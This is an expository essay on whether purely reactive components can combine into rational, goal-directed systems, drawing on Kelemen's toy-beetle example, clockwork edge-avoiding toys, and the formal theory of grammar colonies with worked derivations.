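# Can rational, goal-directed behaviour arise from purely reactive parts?

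## What the question asks

A purely reactive system responds only to what it senses at the moment, without remembering, predicting or planning. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and the study of social insects have asked whether a collection of such systems can behave rationally as a whole, acting as though it pursued a goal and chose sensible means to it, when none of its members does so. The question became pressing in robotics around 1990, when Rodney Brooks and others began to doubt that a machine needs an internal model of the world, or any reasoning based on one, to behave usefully. In *A View of Rationality at the End of the Modern Age* (1998), the computer scientist Jozef Kelemen held that components that are not individually rational can combine into a system that is rational, at least in a modest sense.

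Both "reactive" and "rational" have loose senses on which the answer comes too cheaply, so both need pinning down.

### Purely reactive components

The usual definition comes from the theory of software agents. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, takes a set S of states that the environment can be in and a set A of actions open to the agent. In general an agent's choice may depend on the whole sequence of states it has met so far. An agent is purely reactive if the present state alone settles the choice, so that a single function describes everything it does:

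action: S → A

A thermostat is the standard example of a purely reactive part. It turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off otherwise, regardless of what the temperature was an hour ago.

Real sensors do not capture the whole state. Wooldridge therefore adds a function from states to percepts (what the sensors register), and the agent cannot distinguish two states that produce the same percept. For example, a thermostat in a cold room has the same percept whether the door is open or shut. A purely reactive component, then, is a part whose action depends only on what it senses now, with no memory, model of the world or planning.

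A component with even a little memory is not purely reactive. An agent with internal states has a set I of inner conditions, which can be very small, a rule that updates the current condition with each new percept (next: I × P → I, where P is the set of percepts), and a rule that picks the action from the condition (action: I → A). *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that shuttles between a loading place and an unloading place but cannot see whether it is loaded. Midway along the track, it gets the same percept in both directions. A fixed map from percept to action therefore always sends it the same way from there, so it never completes the round trip. (A map that chose at random would eventually complete it by wandering.) One bit of memory solves the problem if the cart sets the bit at the unloading place, clears it at the loading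 place, and uses it to choose whether to drive right or left. People often call machines with two or three inner states "reactive" too, but strictly they are not.

A reactive component need not be stupid. Peshkin and colleagues point out that an agent that can observe everything relevant needs only its latest observation. For example, a hypothetical table listing the best move for every chess position would be purely reactive and would play perfect chess (leaving aside castling and the few other rules that depend on earlier moves). The definition restricts what a part can take into account, but not how well chosen its reactions are. The question is therefore interesting only if the parts are simple as well as reactive, with a few responses to narrow cues. Kelemen (2008), in *Some Questions Inspired by (Membrane Computing Motivated) Language-Theoretic Models*, considers about the simplest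 parts possible. He counts a single rewriting rule as an agent, because it detects one string of symbols and replaces it with another.

### Three standards of rational behaviour

The weakest standard is what Kelemen calls low-level rationality. An agent meets it by keeping some condition true in a changing environment, where the condition would fail without the agent's intervention. His standard example is a toy beetle that does not fall off a table. Kelemen's conditions exclude a stone that stays on the table, because the agent must have at least two possible acts, at least one of them must serve the aim better than the others, and the agent must perform the better one. He concedes that this kind of success is easy to overlook, because an agent that only maintains something can seem to be doing nothing on its own, whereas a robot arm that grasps an object visibly changes the world.

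Coherent choice is a stricter requirement. It means choosing among options without contradictions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should not also prefer cocoa to tea. The traditional reason is that a person with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, develops this idea further. In Kelemen's summary, the agent can describe the states it may find itself in, has finitely many possible acts, and knows how much it values each outcome and how probable each outcome is given each act. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the total value of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

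A fixed reaction can satisfy the basic requirement or violate it. A device that gives every option a fixed score and takes the highest can never make circular choices, but one that compares tea with coffee by price, coffee with cocoa by warmth and cocoa with tea by sweetness easily can. The standards are ordered from weak to strong by how much a system must be able to do, but a system can meet a higher standard while failing a lower one. A perfectly consistent chooser might prefer to walk off the table, while the beetle has no preferences that could be inconsistent, so coherent choice is not simply low-level rationality with something added.

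Flexible goal pursuit is the ability to reach many different goals, or the same goal after circumstances change, by suitable means. A delivery driver has it if she takes the ferry when the bridge is closed and finds her way to a new address the next day. Wooldridge observes that merely goal-directed behaviour is easy to build, since every ordinary computer procedure is a recipe for bringing about some result. But a procedure may crash if one of its assumptions becomes false while it is running, and it carries on even if the goal no longer matters. He says the hard part is building a system that balances sticking to a goal long enough to reach it with detecting when the plan has stopped making sense.

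Descartes already contrasted fixed reactions with flexible behaviour in a passage that the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes. He granted that a machine might ask what you wanted when touched in one spot and cry out that it was hurt when touched in another, but he thought it could never fit its words to the meaning of what someone said to it. Language models now do this routinely, so his prediction was wrong, though the passage still describes what a short list of fixed responses lacks.

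Behaviour that looks goal-directed may not be. Keijzer (2013) discusses a much-repeated account in which the digger wasp *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it in, lays her eggs beside it and closes the hole, so that the grubs hatch next to fresh food. This looks like forethought, but an observer can't tell from watching an undisturbed wasp whether she would find another way if something went wrong.

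These three standards apply to every case that follows, from the toy beetle to ant colonies. Meeting the lowest standard is no evidence that a system also meets the highest.

### Suitable acts and suitable deliberation

Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* draws a further distinction, which is independent of the three standards. Simon noticed that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". In his terms, behaviour is substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals within limits on calories. The goal, the prices and the nutritional requirements determine the right answer. How the shopper arrives at it, which a psychologist would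 want to know, is irrelevant to whether the purchase is substantively rational.

A purely reactive system can behave more rationally than people who reason about what to do. Simon describes experiments in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X's and 30% O's, with a reward for each correct guess. The best policy is to say X every time, which is right 70% of the time. Subjects almost never did this. They looked for a pattern and guessed X about as often as it occurred, which lowers the expected score to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were well-known game theorists who took part at the Rand Corporation. A device whose only reaction was to say X would have beaten nearly everybody else without thinking, although its builder would have had to know that X was the more common symbol.

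Simon's definition of substantive rationality does not require an immediate reaction, although Kelemen later glossed it as the rationality of immediate reaction. A shopper who spends a week on the diet calculation and then buys the right food is just as substantively rational as one who grabs it off the shelf. By Simon's definitions, a purely reactive component can be rational only in the substantive sense. It does not deliberate, so it can be judged only by whether its action suits the goal. This limit applies to the individual component and does not settle whether a whole made of such components can deliberate.

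### The easy answer and what it leaves open

Neurons are not rational, but people think with them and are sometimes rational, so there must be some way to build rational behaviour out of non-rational parts.

A neuron is not strictly a purely reactive part, because its response depends partly on what has recently happened to it. A logic gate in a digital computer is a clearer example, since its output depends, to a good approximation, only on its present inputs. Two gates wired in a loop can store a bit, so the pair has a memory that neither gate has. With enough gates, one can build a computer that runs a planning program, so deliberation can arise from parts that do not deliberate.

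In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett made a related point about explaining the mind. If we explain intelligence by a homunculus, a little man in the head who understands and decides, we still have to explain the homunculus's intelligence. Dennett replaced him with a committee whose members each have a narrower task and less intelligence than the whole. Each member is in turn a committee of still less intelligent members, down to functionaries that only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and "who can be replaced by a machine". The regress is harmless because each step requires less intelligence than the one before.

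Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still thinks this basically right but regrets the word "committee", which suggests a bureaucracy with clear reporting lines. He now thinks that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he stopped the decomposition at least one step too early. The revised account still has no little man, but its parts come to work together through something more like a market than an organisation chart.

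The easy answer gives no guidance on which arrangements work. Most ways of wiring up a heap of gates compute nothing of interest, and brains and computers are elaborate structures, so their success tells us little about a handful of reactions bolted together or a thousand identical robots on a floor. Nor does it tell us how far up the three standards a given arrangement gets. (Whether the whole then really has a goal, or merely repays being described as if it had one, which is the idea behind what Dennett calls the intentional stance, is a further question.)

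Another possibility is that the rationality comes from outside the parts, for instance from their designer. Peshkin and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy in a partly hidden environment is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Running the finished policy may take almost no computation, but an engineer, a training procedure or natural selection first has to do the hard work of finding it.

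Another candidate is the rule of combination, such as a fixed priority, chance or a quorum, that determines which component acts when several could. Suppose a robot has one reaction that drives it towards light and another that turns it away from obstacles. If a lamp stands behind a chair, the two reactions conflict, and the robot's good sense may come from a well-chosen priority between them rather than from either reaction.

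The environment can also serve as memory. A reader who folds down the corner of a page need not remember where she stopped, because she can find her place by the fold. External memory consists of marks or changes in the shared environment that carry information from one action to later ones. It lets even a purely reactive component act on the past, as long as the past has left something the component can sense now. The forgetful cart would need no inner state if it could raise a flag at one end of its trip, lower it at the other, and see it from anywhere on the track. Peshkin and colleagues apply the same idea to learning programs by giving them extra actions that set and clear bits, which the programs then receive as part of their input. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the inner program makes the whole behave optimally. Whether this memory counts as external depends on where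 one draws the boundary, since the bits lie outside the inner program but inside the complete agent.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), the source of the folded-page example, gives the idea a mathematical form. It calls an observation an artifact if making it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. It proves that any history H containing an artifact has a version H′, shorter by one observation, that is equally informative about the next observation O: I(O; H) = I(O; H′), where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Everyday traces often don't provide this guarantee. For example, somebody else may have folded the page.

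Martin and colleagues also ran simulations in which a learning program had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the floor collected more reward than one with 64 weights that could not. This is good evidence that a visible trail can substitute for internal capacity, but weaker evidence about memory, because the experimenters had drawn the path and it showed the solution. In a further experiment, the path formed as the program moved about, which is closer to leaving a trail of breadcrumbs. They again found evidence that the program was using its surroundings as memory.

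The trace can be the agent's own position rather than a mark, because where the agent is affects what it senses next. *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?* (2005) examines a simulated agent with a reactive controller on two tasks that seem, from the outside, to require internal states: orienting by sight when the sensory input is inverted, and telling objects apart. The agent's behaviour was not simply reactive, partly because of its recent history of interaction with its environment.

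## A toy beetle that stays on the table

Kelemen's beetle is a clockwork toy that crawls across a table and turns away whenever it reaches the edge. In 1996 he published a theoretical analysis of the principle behind such toys, *A note on achieving low-level rationality from pure reactivity*. In 1998 he summarised the argument with an example in which the beetle is a ladybug.

Two types of component sit on an imaginary table. One moves straight ahead and the other rotates, and either falls off if it gets too close to the edge. When two components of different types come close together, they join into a machine that can detect the edge and avoid falling. Kelemen concludes that irrational components can form a machine with low-level rationality.

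Low-level rationality requires a changing environment. Kelemen argues that the toy beetle has one, even though the table doesn't seem to change, because its environment consists of its own body and the table together. Each time the beetle moves, its position on the table changes, and if it didn't respond, the statement that it is on the table would soon become false.

The toy beetle does not reason about the table, as most people who played with one as a child know. Somebody who saw only its behaviour might guess that it contained a description of the table, some rules of inference and a strategy for solving problems, like the General Problem Solver, an early artificial intelligence program by Simon and his colleagues. Kelemen found the toy a good classroom example for explaining how such programs work.

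### How the toy works

Krupp's *Mechanical toy* (1938), an American patent, describes a clockwork car that turns away from table edges. A spring drives one rear wheel, and the wheel at the other end of the axle turns freely. The front of the car rests on a fixed bump under the body, almost in line with the driving wheel, so the car runs nearly straight. A small unpowered wheel sits between these three supports, slightly too high to touch the table.

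When the front of the car passes the table's edge, the bump has nothing under it, so the front drops and the small wheel touches the table. Its axle points at the free rear wheel, so it can roll only in a circle around that wheel. The driving wheel keeps pushing and swings the car sharply round. The underside of the bump slopes up towards one side, and as the car turns, this slope slides along the table's edge and lifts the front again. The small wheel leaves the table, and the car runs straight until it reaches another edge.

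*Santa, You Elegant Bastard* (The Finch and Pea, 2010) describes a more recent wind-up car that is closer to Kelemen's two components. Its spring drives the rear wheels and a fifth wheel, which sits sideways between the front and rear wheels and slightly higher. The fifth wheel spins all the time, but on a flat table it doesn't touch the surface. If the front wheels run off the edge, the car tips forward onto the fifth wheel, which turns the car to the right until both front wheels are back on the table. The front wheels are conical, so they don't catch on the edge as they climb back, and their axle wobbles, which keeps the fifth wheel on the table until both have returned.

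In both cars, the tipping of the body serves as sensor and switch. Instructables' *"No Fall" Toy Mechanism* describes a modern replica that also needed no microcontroller or electronic sensor, though its maker used design software to get the centre of mass right and a scientific calculator for the geometry.

### The two components on a grid

Treating the table as a four-by-four grid makes it easier to separate what each component does from what the combination does. Square (2,2) is in the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom. At each step, the forward-mover advances one square, and the turner makes a quarter turn to the right without leaving its square. The joined machine turns right if the next square would be off the table and otherwise advances. All three start at (2,2), facing east.

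| Step | Forward-mover alone | Turner alone | Joined machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,2), east | (2,2), east | (2,2), east |
| 1 | (3,2), east | (2,2), south | (3,2), east |
| 2 | (4,2), east | (2,2), west | (4,2), east |
| 3 | off the table | (2,2), north | (4,2), south |
| 4 | | (2,2), east | (4,1), south |
| 5 | | (2,2), south | (4,1), west |
| 6 | | (2,2), west | (3,1), west |

The joined machine continues through (2,1) to (1,1), which it reaches at step 8. It turns north at step 9 and goes through (1,2) and (1,3) to (1,4), arriving at step 12. It turns east at step 13 and crosses (2,4) and (3,4) to reach (4,4) at step 16. It turns south at step 17, passes (4,3), and at step 19 is at (4,2) facing south, as it was at step 3. Since its position and heading determine its next move, it repeats the same sixteen steps for ever, walking clockwise round the rim.

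The beetle would have stayed on the table whichever square it started on and whichever way it faced, because its rule never lets it step off.

### What the joining adds

The joined machine's rule tests whether the next square is off the table, which neither component does. Kelemen's summary has the same gap, since he asks us to assume that the machine formed by two components can identify the edge and does not derive this from anything the components do. A sceptic could say that the joined machine behaves rationally because it was given an extra sensor.

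Other ways of combining the same two acts on the grid show that the sceptic has a point. Suppose the machine alternates between advancing and turning right. From (2,2), facing east, it goes round a block of four squares and never falls, without sensing anything. From (4,2), facing east, it falls at once. For each heading, alternation is safe from nine of the sixteen squares, so whether the machine survives depends on where it starts. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose between advancing and turning, it is certain to fall eventually, because four advances in a row carry it off from any square and the coin will at some point produce them. Only the version with the edge test is safe from every starting position.

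The wind-up car is a better example than the grid because its parts gain edge detection by being on the same body. No wheel in The Finch and Pea's car detects anything by itself. Detection depends on the gap between the fifth wheel and the table, which exists only once the wheels are mounted together. So a machine can sense something that none of its parts can, without a separate sensor.

This works only if the parts fit together correctly. If the fifth wheel were level with the others, it would push the car sideways all the time, and if it were much higher, it would never touch the table. Krupp complained that earlier toys were complicated, had ungainly projecting parts or failed to work properly. Inventors have an interest in criticising earlier designs, but it is believable that most arrangements of wheels and springs would drive straight off the table. In Kelemen's story the components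 meet by accident, without a designer, but he in effect does the designer's work himself by stipulating that any mover and any turner will join up correctly.

Besides something to drive it and something to turn it, each car needs a part that Kelemen's story lacks, a front support that drops when the table ends. Krupp's car has no separate turner, because the same wheel drives it forwards and swings it round. The toy's behaviour therefore doesn't show that it consists of a mover and a turner, although it is natural to describe what it does in those terms.

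One could repair the example by giving the turner the edge test. It would then do nothing in the middle of the table, turn when it faced the edge, and take priority over the mover whenever both could act. This is a very simple case of what Brooks called a subsumption architecture. The repaired turner is still purely reactive, and the mover still falls off by itself, so Kelemen's conclusion still holds. But the turner now does the sensing itself, so joining it to the mover adds only a body and a priority rule.

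The environment also contributes to this behaviour. The car tips because gravity pulls its front down, and it tips at the right moment because the table is flat and ends abruptly. A participant in a hobbyists' discussion, *Simple Mechanical Device for Edge Sensing*, remarks that the trick works only on absolutely flat surfaces. The car reacts to its own tilt, which a bump could also cause.

### Is the turner irrational?

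Kelemen calls both components irrational, but the word suits the mover better than the turner. On the grid, the turner never leaves (2,2), so if the aim is to stay on the table, it does as well as the beetle. Kelemen says that a turner falls if it comes too close to the edge, but a turner rotates on the spot, so it would be that close only if it started there, drifted or was pushed.

By Kelemen's own conditions, neither component is a candidate for rationality, because each has only one possible act. The turner stays on the table simply because it is idle. "Rational from irrational" therefore overstates the result. Kelemen combines parts that have no choice of act into a machine that has two acts and performs the better one when it matters.

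The aim of staying on the table doesn't explain why anyone would want the mover, either. Away from the edge, advancing and turning are equally safe. At the edge, only advancing can make the toy fall, so the mover creates the danger that the turner averts. Combining them is worthwhile only if the toy is also supposed to travel. The argument is stronger with both aims, because the mover alone travels but falls off, the turner alone stays on but goes nowhere, and the combined machine travels without falling off.

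Many philosophers would still not call this rationality. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, allows that an animal can act for reasons without having concepts, but she requires that its response depend on its intentions as well as on what it perceives. The beetle fails this test, since the same tilt always produces the same turn. Kelemen's claim is more modest and depends on the qualification "low-level".

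### Stopped machines as obstacles

So far the table has held only one machine. Kelemen then considers a table with many components, all with solid bodies. If two components of the same type meet, both stop working and stay where they are. The same happens if a beetle meets a loose component. The stopped machines form a barrier that a beetle can neither sense nor avoid, because it detects only edges. These fatal obstructions can multiply, and Kelemen points out that beetles formed earlier may disappear as a result.

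Under these rules, the number of working machines can only fall. When a mover and a turner join, two working machines become one working beetle. Every other meeting he describes leaves two stopped machines, and nothing restarts them. Six movers and six turners could make at most six beetles. If two of the movers run into each other first, the limit drops to four and at least two turners are left without partners. Each of those turners can stop any beetle that runs into it. A mover that falls off the table also lowers the limit, but it leaves no obstacle behind.

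None of this makes extinction certain. On the four-by-four grid, a beetle that has reached the rim never goes back to the four central squares, so a stopped component at (3,3) cannot block it. If the stopped component is at (3,4), the beetle comes along the top row to (2,4), advances because the next square is on the table, hits the obstacle and stops. A second beetle on the same circuit would then stop behind it at (1,4). Every beetle on an otherwise empty grid ends up walking clockwise round the rim, so a single obstacle there would eventually stop them all.

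Kelemen's student L. Štýbnar, at the Silesian University in Opava, studied situations like these in computer simulations and described them in *Achieving low-level rationality from pure reactivity – some empirical observations*, written for a cybernetics meeting in Vienna in April 1998. Kelemen mentions the work but gives no figures. He comments that even at this simple level the agents' behaviour can become very unpredictable. This leaves open how often the beetles die out and how much that depends on the number of components or the size of the table.

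He also suggests that in such conditions an agent, or a society of agents, is more rational the longer it can survive. This makes low-level rationality a matter of degree, but the measure is awkward for his own example. A turner spinning on the spot in the middle of the grid, where no beetle passes, would count as more rational than every beetle that crashed on the rim, because it would outlast them.

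Toy makers also had to deal with obstacles. An American patent titled *Toy* treats turning away from walls and from table edges as two separate safety features, and aims to combine them in one economical mechanism. The change is easy to make on the grid, where the machine now turns right if the next square is off the table or occupied. With the obstacle still at (3,4), a beetle that again starts at (2,2) turns south when it reaches (2,4), goes down the second column, and comes back up the first. It repeats this loop for ever without hitting anything, but it never reaches (4,4), although the way through the middle of the table is open.

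## Colonies of grammars: simple rewriters with a shared string

The beetle example is weakest where the two components join, because Kelemen simply stipulates that the joined machine can detect the edge. In 1992 he and Alica Kelemenová introduced a mathematical model, which they called a colony, that specifies what each component does and how the components combine. The components are grammars, in the sense used in mathematics and computer science, and they all work on the same string of symbols.

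### Grammars and languages

A grammar in this sense is a set of rules for rewriting strings. Its rules replace nonterminal symbols and leave terminal symbols alone. One nonterminal is the start symbol. For example, take the start symbol S, the terminals a and b, and two rules:

S → aSb
S → ab

Using the first rule twice and then the second gives a derivation, a series of rewriting steps that ends when only terminals remain:

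S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aaabbb

The language of a grammar is the set of all terminal strings it can derive. Here it contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ, where n is at least 1. The grammar doesn't determine which rule to use when both apply, so we can't tell from its language which string it would produce on a particular occasion.

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished four kinds of grammar by the rules they may contain. Leaving aside technicalities about the empty string, each kind in the table can generate everything the kinds above it can, and more.

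| Kind | Permitted rules | A language that needs this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | one nonterminal becomes a terminal, or a terminal followed by a nonterminal | any number of a's, then a b |
| Context-free | one nonterminal becomes any string | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive | the replacement may depend on neighbouring symbols, but never shortens the string | ww, meaning any string of 0s and 1s written twice |
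| Unrestricted | any string containing a nonterminal becomes any other string | some languages that a program can list but not reliably recognise |

For any regular language, some machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it by reading strings from left to right. No such machine exists for aⁿbⁿ, so it is not regular. Suppose a machine with ten states could recognise aⁿbⁿ. There are eleven numbers from 0 to 10, so the machine must be in the same state after reading two different numbers of a's, say 3 and 7. If it accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also wrongly accepts seven a's followed by three b's. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

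Finite languages are simpler than all of these, since a grammar for one amounts to a list of strings.

### What a colony models

Kelemen and Kelemenová wanted to describe the kind of reactive agents roboticists were building. Csuhaj-Varjú's *Colonies* traces the approach to subsumption architectures, and Jonathan Connell had already called the design of one such robot a colony architecture. The model's elements correspond to parts of a robot system as follows.

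| In the colony | What it represents |
|---|---|
| component | purely reactive agent |
| shared string | environment |
| start symbol of a component | the cue that triggers the agent |
| the component's list of strings | the agent's possible acts |
| derivation mode | rule of combination |

Earlier models in the same field had several grammars take turns rewriting one string according to a fixed strategy, like experts sharing a blackboard. Csima (2002), in *Grammar systems theory*, explains that a colony has no such strategy and no master component. A component can act whenever its start symbol is in the string, and if several could act, the model doesn't specify which one does. The environment changes only when a component rewrites part of it.

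Păun (1995), in *On the Generative Capacity of Colonies*, gives the most compact definition. A colony is a list

σ = (T, (S₁, F₁), …, (Sₙ, Fₙ), w)

where T is the set of terminals and w is the string that the colony starts with. Component i has a start symbol Sᵢ and a finite list Fᵢ of non-empty strings, which may contain terminals and the start symbols of other components. Two components may have the same start symbol. In the basic derivation mode, one component at a time replaces one occurrence of its start symbol with a string from its list. The colony's language consists of all the strings of terminals that it can reach in this way.

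In the original definition, each component is a regular grammar that generates a finite language. Păun keeps only the list of strings in that language, because it doesn't matter how the component generates them.

A component's own start symbol never appears in its list, so no component can trigger itself. A colony with one component therefore generates a finite language, because the component replaces each occurrence of its start symbol in w once and then has nothing left to react to. Without this restriction, a component could have the list {aSb, ab} and generate all of aⁿbⁿ by itself.

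### Equal numbers without counting

Two components can produce aⁿbⁿ within the restriction. In an example from Freund, Kelemen and Păun (2003), in *A Note on Emergence in Multi-Agent String Processing Systems*, the first component has the start symbol A and the list {aB}. The second has the start symbol B and the list {Ab, b}. The colony starts with the string A, and for n = 3 the derivation runs:

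A ⇒ aB ⇒ aAb ⇒ aaBb ⇒ aaAbb ⇒ aaaBbb ⇒ aaabbb

The first component acts at steps 1, 3 and 5, adding an a each time. The second acts at steps 2, 4 and 6, adding a b each time. At steps 2 and 4 it also restores A, which lets the process continue, and at step 6 it omits A, which ends the process. The string has equal numbers of a's and b's whenever it contains A, and one more a than b's whenever it contains B. Since the second component always acts last, the finished string has equal numbers of a's and b's.

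The capital letter always stands between the a's and the b's, so each new a goes on its left and each new b on its right. The capital also determines which component acts next. The string therefore serves as an external memory for the two components, which have no memory of their own and do not count the letters.

Freund and colleagues point out that the two components in isolation can produce only aB, Ab and b. (The next section discusses whether the jump from three strings to infinitely many should be called emergence.) They also report that the older kind of system, in which grammars take turns at a blackboard, generates only regular languages if its grammars are regular. A colony can generate non-regular languages with even weaker components because they don't all share the same nonterminals. In the older systems the grammars do share them, and a regular rule puts its nonterminal at the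 end of what it writes, so the string can grow only at its end. In the colony, A is the first component's start symbol but an ordinary terminal for the second, which can put it in front of a b. The colony can then insert new symbols in the middle of the string.

### Basic colonies and context-free grammars

Kelemen and Kelemenová proved that colonies in the basic mode generate exactly the context-free languages. These include properly nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages. The easiest proof is a translation from colonies to context-free grammars and back, which Nederhof set out in *Comments on Csuhaj-Varjú* in 1996.

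To turn a colony into a grammar, write each component's list as rules. The colony for aⁿbⁿ becomes

A → aB
B → Ab
B → b

and a new start symbol gets one rule that leads to the colony's starting string. Every rule has a single nonterminal on the left, so the grammar is context-free. A step of the colony replaces one occurrence of one start symbol, which is also what a step of the grammar does. The two can therefore follow each other step by step, and they generate the same language. (Nederhof needs one more set of rules, because the definition he discusses allows a terminal of the colony to be a start symbol as well.)

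In the other direction, each rule of the grammar becomes a component. S → ab becomes a component with the start symbol S and the list {ab}. But S → aSb would become a component that triggers itself, which Păun's definition forbids. A fresh symbol S′ solves the problem. One component has the start symbol S and the list {aS′b}, and another has the start symbol S′ and the list {S}. The colony then reaches aabb in three steps instead of two:

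S ⇒ aS′b ⇒ aSb ⇒ aabb

S′ can only turn back into S, so the extra step adds no new strings. Păun doesn't allow empty strings in the lists, so rules that erase a symbol have to be removed. A standard conversion does this for any context-free grammar and loses at most the empty string, which Păun disregards when he compares languages.

The proof also implies that no basic colony can generate the language ww, however many components it has, because ww is not context-free. Nederhof shows that even if each component could choose from any regular language, which may be infinite, instead of from a finite list, colonies in the basic mode would still generate only the context-free languages.

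### More components, more languages

Within that limit, one component can generate only finite languages, two components can generate aⁿbⁿ, and adding more continues to extend the range of languages a colony can generate.

Consider the language whose strings repeat either ab or aab any number of times but never mix the two. A colony with five components generates it:

| Start symbol | List |
|---|---|
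| S | A, B |
| A | abA′, ab |
| A′ | A |
| B | aabB′, aab |
| B′ | B |

Four components would not be enough. The colony can repeat ab without limit only if some start symbol reappears after being rewritten. A start symbol can't be rewritten directly into a string that contains it, so the cycle has to pass through at least two start symbols. The cycle for aab also needs two. The cycles can't share a symbol, since the colony could then switch from one to the other and mix the blocks. The starting string can't contain a symbol from either cycle. If it contained A, for instance, the colony could put ab into every string it made. The starting string therefore needs a fifth symbol that belongs to neither cycle.

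With n kinds of block (ab, aab, aaab and so on), the same reasoning gives 2n + 1 components, so no fixed number is enough for every context-free language. Păun used these languages to prove a similar result for another derivation mode. Kelemen and Kelemenová had already shown that, in the basic mode, each additional component makes new languages possible.

In the basic mode, the number of different start symbols is what counts, because two components that react to the same symbol can do no more than one component with both lists. This is no longer true when the rule of combination changes.

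### Changing only the rule of combination

Păun shows that colonies still generate exactly the context-free languages if a component may replace any number of occurrences of its start symbol at once, or any number up to some maximum. These changes to the rule make no difference because a component that can replace three occurrences together could also replace them one after another and get the same string. A new rule extends what colonies can generate only if it links the replacement of one occurrence to the replacement of others.

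The terminal mode does this by making the active component replace every occurrence of its start symbol. Păun's example has three components, here with simpler letters. The first has the start symbol A and the list {BB}, the second has B and {A}, and the third has A and {a}. Starting from A, one derivation is:

A ⇒ BB ⇒ AA ⇒ BBBB ⇒ AAAA ⇒ aaaa

Each round doubles the number of A's until the third component turns them all into a's. The number of a's in a finished string is therefore always a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). This language is not context-free. In the basic mode the same three components could produce any number of a's, because some A's could double while others became a's.

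The result also depends on two separate components reacting to A. If one component had the list {BB, a}, it could replace one A by BB and the next by a in the same step, since the terminal mode doesn't require identical replacements, and any number of a's would again be possible. So the division of the rules among the components, which made no difference in the basic mode, now affects which strings the colony can generate. Colonies in the terminal mode can generate every context-free language and some languages that are not context-free, although Păun shows that colonies with only two components generate only context-free languages.

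In the "exactly k" mode, a component must replace exactly k occurrences of its start symbol or not act at all. Take k = 2, a component with the start symbol A and the list {aBa, aba}, and a component with the start symbol B and the list {A}. The colony starts with AA:

AA ⇒ aBaaBa ⇒ aAaaAa ⇒ aabaaaabaa

The result is aabaa written twice. If the first component had instead replaced one A by aBa and the other by aba, the string would contain only one B. No component would then have two symbols to replace, and the derivation would stop without a finished string. The two halves therefore have to grow and finish together. The colony generates all strings that consist of aⁿbaⁿ written twice with the same n, and this language is not context-free. In the basic mode, n could differ between the halves.

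However, such a colony can't generate some very simple languages. It has to replace at least k symbols, none of them by the empty string, so it never produces a string shorter than k. Requiring a larger k doesn't make colonies more powerful. Păun proves that the "exactly k" mode can generate aⁿbⁿ written k times in a row, but the same mode with any other number can't. He also proves that, for k of 2 or more, the mode can't generate the set of strings whose lengths are the powers of two. Any infinite language such a colony generates contains strings whose lengths increase for ever in equal steps, whereas the gaps between powers of two keep growing.

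Another of Păun's variations comes close to giving the colony a goal. He reasons that a system built to solve a problem has a target, and he represents that target as a fixed pattern, a regular language. The colony may take a step only if the new string fits the pattern or is finished. With this addition, colonies in the basic mode generate every context-sensitive language.

The proof shows that the extra power comes from checking the whole string against the pattern. The components stay as simple as before, and the check is not one of them. Suppose the colony has to imitate the rule AB → CD, which applies only where A and B are neighbours. One component marks an A and another marks a B, but neither can detect what is next to its symbol. The string with both marks fits the pattern only if the marked B directly follows the marked A. Other components then turn the marked pair into CD, one symbol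 at a time, in an order that the pattern enforces.

### Colonies whose components act at the same time

The modes so far let one component act at a time. In parallel colonies, every component whose start symbol is in the string must act in the same step, and each rewrites one occurrence. A conflict arises if two components react to B and the string contains only one B. In the strongly competitive version, the derivation then stops, and the unfinished string doesn't count as output. In the weakly competitive version, as many components as possible act, each on a different occurrence, and the derivation continues.

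Kelemenová (2020), in *Variants of grammar systems*, gives a strongly competitive colony for ww. It contains two identical copies of each of four components:

| Start symbol | List | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0B, 1C | 2 |
| B | A, X | 2 |
| C | A, X | 2 |
| X | the empty string | 2 |

The colony starts with AA, and each A grows into one half of the finished string. B records that the latest symbol was 0 and C that it was 1. One derivation is:

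AA ⇒ 0B0B ⇒ 0A0A ⇒ 01C01C ⇒ 01X01X ⇒ 0101

If the first step had produced 0B1C, two components would have competed for a single B, and the derivation would have stopped. It would also have stopped if one half had gone on with A while the other ended with X. Both halves must therefore add the same symbol each time and finish together. (Unlike Păun, Kelemenová allows components to write the empty string, which is how X disappears.)

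In the basic mode, the same components would generate every string of 0s and 1s with at least two symbols, because the halves would grow independently. The weakly competitive rule would give the same result, since the string never contains more than two of any capital letter and there are two components for each. So the copying depends entirely on blocking mismatched strings.

The blocking also makes most attempts fail. Suppose every component chose between its two strings by a fair coin toss, and let P be the chance of a finished string. The halves add the same symbol with probability 1/2. After that, both stop with probability 1/4 and both continue with probability 1/4. So P = 1/2 × (1/4 + P/4), which gives P = 1/7. Six out of seven attempts would get stuck, and most of the successful ones would produce only 00 or 11. The theorem that the colony generates ww describes what it can produce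 if somebody disregards the failures.

No single component could enforce the strongly competitive rule, because doing so requires comparing the number of B's with the number of components that react to B. But a more local rule would be enough for this colony. If only the components competing for a scarce symbol jammed, rather like Kelemen's colliding beetles, a mismatched string would still get stuck, because every capital letter in it would be scarce.

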